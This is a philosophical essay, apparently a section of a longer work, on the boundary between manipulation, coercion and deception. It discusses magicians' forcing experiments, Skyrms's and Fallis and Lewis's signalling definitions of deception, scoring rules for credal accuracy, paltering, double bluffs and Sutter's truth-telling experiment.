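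In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a professional magician approached 31 people in a public place and tried two techniques for getting them to choose the card he intended. In the first, he flicked through the deck, let one card show for slightly longer than the rest, and asked the spectator to pick a card mentally. In the second, he held out the deck and moved it so that the intended card reached the spectator's fingers just as they took one. The first technique worked on 14 people and the second on 17. Spectators then rated how free they had felt, from 0 (free) to 1 (forced). The average was 0.14 when the technique had worked and 0.11 when it had failed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

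In a laboratory version, 20 people watched videos of a magician flicking through a deck. They chose the card that stayed visible longest in 21% of trials, compared with about 2% expected by chance. They rated these choices as somewhat more forced, especially when the card had been visible for more than a fifth of a second. Both experiments show that people can miss an influence on their choice, but neither restricted their options, since every spectator could have picked any card.

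Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn (2021), in *The Magician's Choice*, tested a technique called Equivoque, which restricts the outcome. The experimenter lays out four cards and asks the participant to touch two. If the target card is one of them, she takes away the other two. If it isn't, she takes away the two that the participant touched. She then asks the participant to touch one of the remaining cards, and again takes away the one that isn't the target. The trick works because "touch" doesn't specify whether the participant is choosing a card to keep or to remove. Participants can touch any cards, but they always end up with the target.

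In the first experiment, the researchers analysed ratings from 97 participants. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave an average of 80 for how free they had felt to touch the cards they wanted, and 53 for how much their choices had affected which card they ended up with. The first rating was reasonable, since they were free to touch any card, but the second was mistaken, because their choices had no effect. None said they had understood the trick. In a second experiment, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row, and their ratings of impact did not change significantly.

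The third experiment comes closest to comparing a hidden restriction with an open one. It used four holiday destinations instead of cards, and all 84 participants ended up with Paris. For 40 of them, the experimenter used Equivoque. She told the other 44 at the start that they would get Paris, before asking them to touch two destinations and then one.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Hidden restriction | Open restriction |
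|---|---|---|
| Freedom to touch the destinations they wanted | 87 | 76 |
| Impact of their choices on the final destination | 62 | 44 |

Hiding the restriction made people feel more in control, but the ratings in the open condition are surprisingly high. One reason is that 11 of the 44 participants forgot the experimenter had said they would get Paris. If people can forget even an announced restriction, the impact scale can't measure very exactly what they believed about their options.

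Some people in the hidden condition may also have half-noticed. Participants in that condition agreed less that they had chosen the final destination if the experimenter kept what they touched in one round and discarded it in the other. Their agreement averaged 45, compared with 75 for those whose choices she treated the same way in both rounds. However, the second group includes people who touched Paris both times and may simply have wanted it.

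Many participants seem to have gained a false belief, not just missed a true one. If you touch some cards and someone then hands you "your card", you naturally assume that your touch affected which card you got. In equivoque, the experimenter is like the pickpocket who leaves a newspaper in your pocket, because she restricts the outcome and also gives you misleading evidence that she hasn't.

### Hidden purposes

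In none of the five variants of the crossing case does A tell B that the aim is to make money from the ferry. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad holds that hiding a purpose in this way makes all manipulation deceptive. Cohen reconstructs his argument as two premises:

1. All manipulation involves hiding one's true intentions.
2. Hiding one's intentions gives the other person a false belief about one's state of mind, and so deceives them.

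If both premises are true and the open closure is manipulation, A deceives B even though B watches it happen.

Cohen argues against the first premise with a case of manipulation that the victim sees through. Two parents are discussing whether to go camping, and the one who wants to go asks the children, who cheer. The other parent recognizes the manipulation but agrees to the trip to avoid disappointing them. In Lorini and Sartor's terms, the first parent has changed the payoffs, since refusing now means upsetting the children.

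Bělohrad replies that even when a victim sees through the manipulation, the manipulator could not have been explicit about it. Cohen answers that this is sometimes false. For example, doctors can tell patients that a pill is a placebo, and there is growing evidence that it still works.

Bělohrad also defends his view by arguing that people who see through an influence and still can't resist it have been coerced, not manipulated. Cohen thinks this would excuse far too much. People usually aren't to blame for what others coerce them to do, so an unfaithful husband could excuse himself by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Cohen also mentions the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there and prescribe the drugs anyway, but it would be absurd to say that the representatives coerced them.

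Cohen's reply to the first premise is convincing, and the camping trip is enough to refute that premise. Restrictions provide an even clearer example because, unlike false reports, they can still work after their purpose is fully explained. A could say to B, "I'm closing this bridge so that you'll take my ferry", and B would still have no bridge to cross. If A admitted putting up the false sign for the same reason, B would ignore it and walk across.

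Cohen disputes the second premise, arguing that keeping quiet about one's intentions is usually just reticence. We expect people to tell us the truth, but not all their motives, and a duty to disclose them all would invade their privacy. He gives the example of Nicole, whose neighbour Isaac has felt worthless since his stroke. She was about to buy a shelf she needed when she remembered that Isaac was proud of his carpentry. She tells him that she needs a shelf, and he eagerly offers to make it. He thinks she came for help, but her purpose was to help him. According to Cohen, Nicole has manipulated Isaac but not deceived him.

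This reply is weaker because Cohen himself says that Nicole intentionally gave Isaac a false belief about her intention, which is deception by the traditional definition. It may be kind and harmless, but it is still deception. Cohen is right, though, that hiding a purpose doesn't always deceive. If B watches A close the bridge and never wonders why, B is only ignorant of A's purpose. A would deceive B about that purpose by wearing a maintenance worker's jacket so that B assumes the bridge needs repairs.

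Cohen also denies the converse, that all deception is manipulation. A man in a bad mood tells a passer-by that he doesn't know whether the street leads to the market. He does know, but he wants to avoid a conversation. Cohen says the man deceives the passer-by without manipulating him, because he isn't exploiting the passer-by's psychology or using him in a scheme.

### Coercion

Coercion is the most obvious way to restrict someone without deceiving them. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, distinguish it from manipulation by what the target knows. (BIAT stands for "bringing it about that".) Slightly simplified, their definitions are:

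- Coercion: Eᵢ (Eⱼ φ and Kⱼ Eᵢ Eⱼ φ)
- Manipulation: Eᵢ (Eⱼ φ and not Kⱼ Eᵢ Eⱼ φ)

Here Eᵢ means "i deliberately brings it about that", and Kⱼ means "j knows that". In both coercion and manipulation, i gets j to do something, but a coercer makes sure that j knows this, while a manipulator makes sure that j doesn't. For example, a robber points a gun at his victim so that the victim will know he is under pressure.

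Leturc and Bonnet also count preventing someone from doing something as manipulation, provided that the manipulator conceals it. In their example, a hacker cuts one machine off from the rest of a computer network without that machine registering an attack. The secret closure fits if A makes sure that B doesn't find out who closed the bridge. Like Bělohrad, Leturc and Bonnet treat concealment as essential to manipulation, but for them concealment only requires that the target doesn't know, or doesn't believe, that the manipulator is steering them. The target need not have a false belief, so their definition allows manipulation without deception.

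Their definition of coercion is too broad. They describe coercion as influence by means of pressure, but their formula contains nothing about pressure. If agent 1 eats the apple to get agent 2 to eat the banana, and makes sure that agent 2 knows this, the formula counts it as coercion. It would also count A as coercing B by halving the ferry fare and telling B why. The robber is just as open about his aim, but he differs from these two because he threatens his victim with something terrible. Before he arrived, the victim could keep both his wallet and his life, and now he has to give up one of them.

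Many philosophers place manipulation between coercion and honest argument. Cohen traces a common version of this view to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's 1986 book on informed consent, which treats manipulation as predictable influence by means other than coercion or rational persuasion. Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish manipulating people's options from manipulating their information. The open closure changes B's options, the false sign changes B's information, and the secret closure changes both if A stages it as an accident. Faden and Beauchamp's distinction is close to the one between regimentation and persuasion, except that persuasion in Bonnet and colleagues' sense includes telling people the truth.

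Some manipulation doesn't fit easily into either category. Faden and Beauchamp have a third category for psychological manipulation. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives a possible example in a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and eventually had him lecturing from the hallway. They didn't remove any of his options or tell him anything false, although their show of attention may have misled him about what interested them.

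A single act can also belong to more than one category. If the robber's gun is a toy, he is using deception to coerce the victim, who could safely keep his wallet but hands it over because he falsely believes he would otherwise be shot. As with the false sign, the better option is still available, but the victim believes it isn't.

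## True information that rules out possibilities

In the true warning, A tells B that the tunnel is flooded and B takes the ferry. It seems obvious that A hasn't deceived B, because B has learned something true and gained no false belief. Under the best-known formal definition of deception, however, a true signal can be deceptive because it makes false possibilities seem more probable. When beliefs come in degrees, ruling out one possibility raises the probability of the remaining ones, and at most one of those is true.

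### Skyrms's definition

Brian Skyrms gave this definition in his book *Signals* (2010). In the passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, a signal deceives if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains misinformation, which means that it moves the probability of some state in the wrong direction. It either lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual.
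2. The sender sends it systematically.
3. It benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver.

Skyrms writes about probabilities rather than credences because he wants the definition to cover bacteria, which exchange signals without having beliefs. When the receiver has beliefs, the probabilities are its credences.

The third condition requires a baseline for measuring benefit. Skyrms doesn't state one explicitly, but according to Fallis and Lewis, he compares each party's payoff with what that party would have got if the receiver had known the actual state for certain.

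If A puts up the false sign regularly, it meets all three conditions. It lowers B's credence that the bridge is open, and it leaves A better off and B worse off than if B had known the truth.

With only two possible states, lowering the probability of the actual state means raising the probability of the other. With three or more, a signal can raise the probability of both the actual state and a false one by ruling out a third. The dispute about Skyrms's definition is mainly about such signals.

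### A game with three states

Skyrms's example is a game with three equally likely states. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an animal species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. A female knows her type and sends a signal to the male, who then chooses where they will try to mate. In each cell of the table, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

| State | Dry land | Water | Beach |
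|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2. Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3. Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the female is aquatic, she and the male both do best in the water. Otherwise, she does best on the beach, but he would do slightly better on land if she is terrestrial and in the water if she is amphibious.

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, which in effect means "I'm not aquatic", and aquatic females use a different one. When a male receives the shared signal, his credences in the three states go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Land and water now have an expected payoff of 5 each, and the beach has a sure payoff of 8, so he chooses the beach. When he receives the other signal, he knows the female is aquatic and chooses the water. This is an equilibrium because the females always get 10, the highest payoff in the game,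 and the males can't do better given what they know.

Under Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female who sends the shared signal deceives the male. The signal raises his credence that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, although she isn't. Amphibious females always send it. If the male had known her type, he would have chosen the water. She would then have got 2 instead of 10, and he would have got 10 instead of 8. The same reasoning applies to a terrestrial female, except that the male would have chosen dry land.

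Skyrms calls the shared signal a half-truth and says the sender manipulates the receiver. He also argues against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible, using a modified version of the game in which every signal works like this one.

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects to the word "half-truth": "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." The female has said something true but less informative than what she knows.

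### Compared with silence

Skyrms compares the shared signal with full knowledge. We could also compare it with the females sending no signals. The male's credences then stay at 1/3 each, so his expected payoffs are about 3.3 for land, 6.7 for water and 5.3 for the beach, and he always chooses the water.

| Payoffs (female, male) | Terrestrial | Amphibious | Aquatic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
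| No signals | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 10 | 4, 6.7 |
| Shared signal | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 10, 10 | 10, 8.7 |
| Full knowledge | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | 10, 10 | 4.7, 10 |

On average the signals help the male, raising his payoff from 6.7 to 8.7. But when the female is amphibious, they reduce his payoff from 10 to 8. Without the signal he would have gone to the water, which in this case is the best place for him, but her true signal leads him away from it.

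Without a signal, the male goes to the water partly because the female might be aquatic. The signal removes that reason, and he can't know that going there would have been right by luck. Similarly, a driver who avoids a motorway because of a false rumour that it is closed may happen to miss an accident. If a friend corrects the rumour, the driver may take the motorway and get stuck behind the accident. The true information leaves the driver worse off, but the friend hasn't deceived anyone.

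Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2018), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, also use a no-signal baseline, which is each party's average payoff when the receiver does the best it can without signals. The male's baseline is 6.7, and with signals he always gets at least 8. They conclude that the females are strategically withholding information, which they regard as quite different from deception.

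This average shows why males should pay attention to the signal, but it includes a loss of 2 when the female is amphibious. Skyrms is right that an amphibious female gains at the male's expense, even compared with silence. The weak point in his definition is the first condition, since it is doubtful that her signal has misinformed the male about anything.

### The three cups

Fallis and Lewis show this with a street performer who has hidden a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup at random and find it empty. Your credences about where the ball is go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's do. You now know one place where the ball isn't, and it would be absurd to say that the empty cup has misled you. Yet if the ball is under the second cup, your credence in the false state that it's under the first has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so you have received misinformation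 by Skyrms's first condition.

As in the example, whenever evidence rules out one false state and leaves at least one other open, the probability of each remaining false state goes up. Under Skyrms's condition, almost any true but incomplete information therefore counts as misinformation.

It also has odd results when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose that state 1 is actual and your credences in the three states go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This counts as misinformation because state 2, which is false, has become more probable. Going back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would also count as misinformation, because state 3 would become more probable. Going from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) would count as misinformation for the same reason. But the two steps that take you from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) clearly improve your credences overall, because together they raise the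 probability of the actual state and lower the probability of both false ones.

The cups are an objection to the first condition of Skyrms's definition, and interests come in only in the third. The objection therefore isn't answered by pointing out that nobody chose which cup you would turn over, whereas the female's signal serves her own interests. A better defence would drop the requirement that the receiver ends up with worse beliefs. Deceiving someone would then include merely preventing them from learning more, as it does for Chisholm and Feehan. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, describes Skyrms's signals as failing to make the receiver as well off epistemically as she could have been. He argues that Kant would therefore not have counted them as deception. But Fallis and Lewis list the same article among the works that accept the broader definition.

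Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reject this broader definition because they think hiding the truth is different from deceiving. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste unpleasant and look alike, so a predator that sees a monarch can't tell it from a viceroy. Seeing the monarch raises the probability that a viceroy is present, even though none is. The monarch's wings would therefore misinform the predator by a test like Skyrms's, but the predator is right that the butterfly tastes bad, which is what matters to it.

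The narrower definition seems right about the shared signal. Before the female signalled, the male was unsure whether she was terrestrial or amphibious, and he was equally unsure afterwards. She exploited his uncertainty, but she didn't create or increase it.

### Mixed signals

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they replace his test for misinformation. They say a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's credences as a whole less accurate. They then describe a second way of signalling in the same game, with the same payoffs, that counts as deceptive by this test.

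Terrestrial females now signal "terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "amphibious" the other 2/9. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females still have a signal of their own. A male who receives the "terrestrial" signal has credences of (7/9, 2/9, 0). Dry land has an expected payoff of 70/9, or about 7.8, just below the 8 he can get on the beach, so he chooses the beach. He chooses it after the "amphibious" signal for the same reason. Every female gets 10, as before, and males get 8 from terrestrial and amphibious females and 10 from aquatic ones.

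But when an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the male's credence in the actual state falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and his credence that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 7/9. On the other hand, he correctly rules out that she is aquatic. To show that his credences are less accurate overall, Fallis and Lewis compare them with an intermediate set, (2/3, 1/3, 0):

- (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than (2/3, 1/3, 0), because it gives less credence to the actual state and more to a false one.
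- (2/3, 1/3, 0) is no more accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both give 1/3 to the actual state, and piling the rest onto a single false state can't be an improvement.
- So the signal has left the male's credences further from the truth than the equal ones he started with.

For Fallis and Lewis, then, an amphibious female deceives the male with a mixed signal but not with the shared one, even though he goes to the same beach and they each get the same payoff with either signal. This isn't a serious objection in itself, because people can believe a lie and do what they would have done anyway, and we would still say the liar deceived them.

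A more serious question is whether the female benefits from misleading the male. She gets 10 when she misleads him, but she would also get 10 from the shared signal, which doesn't mislead him, so her benefit seems to come from keeping him unsure of her type. Fallis and Lewis consider the related worry that the species would settle on misleading signals only by accident. They reply that the game has many equilibria with misleading signals. This shows that such signals could easily arise, but not that anyone benefits from their being misleading.

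Another of their games is more convincing on this point. The species is similar, but the payoffs differ and the females have only two signals, X and Y.

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Terrestrial females always send X and aquatic females always send Y. Amphibious females send X 2/7 of the time and Y otherwise. The male does best by choosing act 1 after X and act 3 after Y. When an amphibious female sends X, she gets 5 instead of 2 and the male gets 0 instead of 2. His credences after X are again (7/9, 2/9, 0), so the signal misleads him, and this time she gains from sending it.

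Skyrms's definition does not count this case as deception. If the male had known that the female was amphibious, he would have chosen act 2 and she would have got 10, so she does worse than in the outcome Skyrms uses for comparison. But she had no signal that would have told him her type. Skyrms's definition is therefore too narrow as well as too broad, because it compares the sender's payoff with an outcome that the sender may be unable to bring about.

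Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver lose something. White lies told to spare others embarrassment still deceive. The receiver's loss also doesn't explain why the sender sends a misleading signal, whereas the sender's gain does.

Under their own test, X eventually stops being misleading in this game. Amphibious females get a higher payoff from X, so they will send it more and more often, until they always do. The male's credences after X are then (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in the three cups, which the test does not count as misleading. Yet he still chooses act 1 and gets 0 from every amphibious female. Fireflies that mimic another species' mating signal raise a similar difficulty, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of what signals mean so that mimicry counts as misleading.

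### Measuring accuracy

Fallis and Lewis could settle the mixed signals without a formula because the comparison comes out the same way on any reasonable measure. Other cases need an accuracy measure, a rule that scores how close a set of credences is to the truth. The two best-known measures work as penalties, so a lower number means greater accuracy:

- Brier penalty = (1 − credence in the actual state)² + the sum of the squared credences in all the false states
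- Logarithmic penalty = −ln(credence in the actual state), where ln is the natural logarithm

The Brier measure squares distances so that it doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose you are 70% confident of rain. With plain distances, you would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from claiming certainty. With squared distances, you expect 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.3 from claiming certainty. Most philosophers who work on accuracy require measures to be strictly proper, meaning that you always expect the lowest penalty from reporting your own credence. The logarithmic measure is strictly proper too.

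In the three-cups case, with the ball under the second cup, learning that one of the other cups is empty lowers the Brier penalty from (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67 to (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5. The logarithmic penalty falls from ln 3 = 1.10 to ln 2 = 0.69. Both measures therefore support the view that this information isn't misleading. For the misleading mixed signal, the Brier penalty rises from 0.67 to (7/9)² + (7/9)² = 1.21 and the logarithmic penalty from 1.10 to 1.50.

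The logarithmic penalty depends only on your credence in the actual state, while the Brier penalty is also higher when the rest of your credence is concentrated on fewer false states. If you give the actual state 1/3, your logarithmic penalty is 1.10 however you distribute the other 2/3. Your Brier penalty is 0.67 if you split the 2/3 equally between two false states, and 0.89 if you put it all on one.

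Skyrms uses a logarithmic measure elsewhere in *Signals* to calculate how much information a signal carries. Fallis and Lewis suggest that it would have made sense for him to use the logarithmic penalty here too. A signal would then mislead only if it lowered the probability of the actual state, which the shared signal doesn't do.

### The unhelpful witness

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* proposes a definition of deception based on the logarithmic measure, and a commenter objects with an example. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be to the north, east, south or west. A witness knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and name the right direction, and one third want to hinder and name the opposite one. The seeker knows these proportions.

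The object is in the north, and a hindering witness says "south". The seeker reasons that either the witness is helpful and the object is in the south, or the witness is hindering and the object is in the north. Since helpful witnesses are twice as common, the seeker's credence in south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and the credences in east and west fall to 0. But the credence in north, where the object is, also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3.

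The seeker naturally goes south, directly away from the object, which looks like a plain case of successful deception. The Brier penalty rises from (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75 to (2/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.89, so by that measure the witness has misled the seeker. But the logarithmic penalty falls from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 3 = 1.10, which means the witness has made the seeker's credences more accurate by the logarithmic measure.

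The measures disagree because the witness's answer has two effects, which we can separate. It rules out east and west, which alone would take the seeker to a credence of 1/2 each for north and south. It then tilts the balance from north towards south. Both measures treat ruling out east and west as an improvement and the tilt as a change for the worse:

| Seeker's credences (north, south) | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
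|---|---|---|
| At the start (1/4, 1/4) | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| With east and west ruled out (1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After the tilt (1/3, 2/3) | 0.89 | 1.10 |

The improvement outweighs the damage by the logarithmic measure but not by the Brier measure. Ruling out east and west doesn't help a seeker who then heads south. Going east or west would have been better, since the object would have been off to one side instead of directly behind. It seems wrong for a definition of deception to excuse the witness because part of the answer was useful. We can avoid this by comparing the seeker's final credences with those of someone who had learned only that the object was in the north or the south. On that comparison, the witness misled the seeker by both measures.

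Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the measures in their discussion of deceptive signals, and they accept that this leaves them without exact conditions for when a signal misleads. This matters because, in the witness example, whether a fairly ordinary lie counts as deception depends on which measure they choose.

### When ruling out a falsehood makes things worse

The witness example favours the Brier measure, which is also the most popular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two attempts to show that the Brier measure is the only correct one. But it has its own problem with true information.

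Lewis and Fallis's *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* describes a detective who is certain that one of three men, Tom, Dick or Harry, committed a murder. Tom did it, but the detective's credences are 1/7 for Tom and 3/7 each for Dick and Harry. New evidence then clears Harry and has no bearing on whether it was Tom or Dick. The detective's credences become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry, so Dick is still three times as probable as Tom. The Brier penalty, which is higher when credences are further from the truth, rises from (6/7)² + (3/7)² + (3/7)² = 54/49, or 1.10, to (3/4)² + (3/4)² = 18/16, or 1.13. By this measure, correctly ruling out Harry made the detective's credences less accurate.

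Lewis and Fallis think this disqualifies the Brier measure. They propose a principle, Elimination, on which your credences become more accurate if you rule out a false possibility and keep your other credences in the same proportions, unless you had given the truth no chance at all. Science often progresses by ruling out false hypotheses, and researchers can rarely rule out every alternative to the true one. Suppose a scientist starts with ten false hypotheses, each three times as probable as the true one, and refutes them one at a time. The Brier penalty rises from 1.03 to 1.13 as the number of false hypotheses falls to one, and drops to 0 only when the scientist refutes the last one.

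Someone can accept this argument without adopting the logarithmic measure, and so can still count the unhelpful witness as deceptive. Lewis and Fallis also discuss a spherical measure, which satisfies Elimination. Its penalty is 1 minus the ratio of the credence in the actual state to the square root of the sum of all the squared credences. In the witness example, this penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

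| Change in credences | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty third cup, or shared signal | 0.67 → 0.50 | 1.10 → 0.69 | 0.42 → 0.29 |
| Misleading mixed signal | 0.67 → 1.21 | 1.10 → 1.50 | 0.42 → 0.73 |
| Unhelpful witness | 0.75 → 0.89 | 1.39 → 1.10 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Clearing Harry | 1.10 → 1.13 | 1.95 → 1.39 | 0.77 → 0.68 |

Only the spherical measure fits both the view that the witness misleads the seeker and the view that clearing Harry is progress. This is some reason to define deception with it, although two examples are hardly enough to settle the matter.

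Dunn (2018) disputes that clearing Harry is progress. Replying to an earlier version of the argument in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, he argues that true evidence can mislead even when it rules out a falsehood. For example, someone may rightly believe that it is Monday or Tuesday, but also have many false beliefs of the form "if it's Monday, then such-and-such". If they learn that it isn't Tuesday, they will draw many false conclusions. Lewis and Fallis answer that this isn't a close parallel, because the person forms new beliefs instead of adjusting credences in a fixed set of possibilities.

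Dunn's other example does use credences. Three claims, P, Q and R, are all true. Someone has a credence of 0.8 that only P is false, and 0.19 that only P is true. Evidence then shows that P is true. Their credence in P rises from 0.2 to 1, but their credences in Q and R each fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Dunn calls this "a bad trade". The evidence ruled out a false possibility, but that possibility matched the truth on two of the three claims, and most of its credence moved to a possibility that matches on only one.

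Lewis and Fallis accept that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others and that this can matter more than accuracy in their sense. But they point out that closeness to the truth makes no difference in the murder case, since "Dick did it" is no closer to the truth than "Harry did it". Dunn replies that even there, the detective has put too much credence in one particular falsehood. Lewis and Fallis agree that this can be bad in itself. A shift from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) would clearly have been a change for the worse. But the detective's evidence also raised Tom's probability, by the same factor as Dick's.

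The disagreement is sharpest when the detective starts with almost no suspicion of Tom. Suppose the detective's credences go from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0). Under Elimination, this still counts as progress, because Tom and Dick both become about twice as probable. Yet the detective was evenly divided between two suspects and is now nearly certain that Dick, who is innocent, is guilty.

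If nobody planned this, it seems fair to blame the detective's starting credences and not the evidence. But suppose Tom knows how the detective thinks and supplies Harry's genuine alibi to get Dick convicted. Tom has then intentionally caused a belief he knows to be false by providing evidence. This meets the traditional definition of deception, although Cohen would object that Tom hasn't communicated a falsehood. Under Elimination, however, Tom's evidence doesn't mislead the detective, so it can't be deceptive in Fallis and Lewis's sense. They meant their definition to be more general than the traditional one, but combined with Elimination it excludes a case that the traditional definition includes.

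Dunn proposes scoring each claim separately and giving more weight to the ones people are interested in. In his example, a forecaster considers whether it will be rainy and whether it will be windy. It will be both, but she gives that a credence of only 0.1, and 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. When she rules out "neither", her credence in rain rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and so does her credence in wind. But her credence in another true claim, that there will be either both or neither, falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Whether she has become more accurate depends on which of these claims people are interested in.

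### The true warning

In the true warning, the tunnel is flooded and B's second choice is the ferry. Suppose the bridge is open but B isn't sure it is. When A mentions the flood, B assigns a higher probability to a false state, in which the tunnel is flooded and the bridge is shut, so the warning contains misinformation by Skyrms's first condition. But B would have taken the ferry even knowing the exact state of both crossings, so A gains nothing and B loses nothing compared with full knowledge. The warning therefore doesn't meet his third condition and isn't deception even on his account.

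The case is different if B's second choice is the bridge. As before, B gets 3 from crossing an open bridge, 1 from the ferry and 0 from walking to a crossing that turns out to be shut. Suppose B's credence that the bridge is open is 0.3, whatever the condition of the tunnel. A knows the bridge is open but tells B only that the tunnel is flooded. B takes the ferry, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 1/3, and gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got with full knowledge. If A gives warnings like this regularly, they count as deception under Skyrms's definition. For Fallis and Lewis, A has only kept B ignorant. This seems the better description, because A has not changed B's credence about the bridge, and without the warning B would have walked to the flooded tunnel and got 0.

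The warning could also change what B thinks about the bridge. Suppose that B expects a river high enough to flood the tunnel to have closed the bridge as well:

| State | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel usable, bridge open | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tunnel usable, bridge shut | 0.05 | 0 |
| Tunnel flooded, bridge open (actual) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Tunnel flooded, bridge shut | 0.15 | 0.75 |

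B's credence in the actual state has risen from 0.05 to 0.25, and B's credences over the four states are more accurate by all three measures. But although the bridge is open, B's credence that it is open has fallen from 0.80 to 0.25, so B takes the ferry. If A mentioned the flood so that B would draw this conclusion, A has used a true statement to deceive B about the bridge, much as Mary used one to deceive John about Valentino. Once the tunnel is flooded, B only needs to know about the bridge, and an accuracy test can detect the deception only if it scores B's credence about the bridge separately, as Dunn's weights would allow.

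## Correcting a false belief

By most definitions, simply removing a false belief, as A does in the true warning, isn't deception. But beliefs rarely change one at a time, and a correction can also give B a new false belief.

Suppose B thinks the bridge fell down last winter. A says, "No, it's still standing, but the engineers were there all day yesterday." Both parts are true, but A doesn't mention that the engineers found nothing wrong. B now thinks the bridge is dangerous and takes the ferry. A has corrected one false belief but, by the traditional definition, has deceived B by replacing it with another.

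### Paltering and the double bluff

Paltering means using true statements to give a false impression. Mary paltered when she told John about Valentino's illness. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an academic books a table as "Dr." so that the restaurant will expect a physician, who is typically richer. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) begins with a 1998 interview in which Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship." His answer was true because he used the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

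A double bluff works because the hearer doesn't believe the statement, unlike a palter, where the hearer believes it and draws a false conclusion from it. Mahon explains the double bluff with a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, complaining that Pavel only said Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, when Pavel really is going to Pinsk.

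Pavel hasn't lied, because he believes what he said. If Trofim had concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, and Pavel had intended this, Pavel would have deceived him by telling the truth. In the joke, Trofim sees through the double bluff and ends up with a true belief.

Mahon's *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* classifies bluffs by how much the speaker thinks his audience trusts him. If he thinks they trust him, he says something false, which is an ordinary bluff. If he thinks they secretly distrust him, he says something true, which is a double bluff. If they openly distrust him, they may expect a double bluff, so he says something false again, which is a triple bluff. In each case he wants them to end up with a false belief, and whether he says something true or false depends only on how he expects them to respond to it.

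The double bluff is a problem for Cohen's narrow definition, by which a deceiver has to communicate a falsehood. Pavel communicates only that he is going to Pinsk, which is true, so Cohen would presumably say that he manipulated Trofim without deceiving him. An evidence-based definition gives the more natural answer that Pavel did deceive him, because to a distrustful listener Pavel's statement is evidence that he is going somewhere else, and he made it for that reason.

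### Telling the truth and hoping for disbelief

Some people use Pavel's strategy when money is at stake. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007; final version 2009) paired 570 people as senders and receivers. Each sender knew how much two options, A and B, would pay each player. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender. The sender told the receiver either that A would earn the receiver more or that B would. The receiver, who knew only this message, then chose an option and never found out whether the message was true. The sender also predicted which option the receiver would choose.

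| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's gain if the receiver chooses B | €1 | €1 | €10 |
| Receiver's loss from choosing B | €1 | €10 | €10 |
| Senders who lied and expected the receiver to choose B | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| Senders who told the truth and expected the receiver to choose B | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Senders who told the truth and expected the receiver to choose A | 31% | 36% | 9% |

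The few remaining senders lied and expected the receiver to choose A. Earlier experiments with this game had counted only false messages as deception. Sutter argues that this count left out senders who told the truth and expected the receiver not to believe them.

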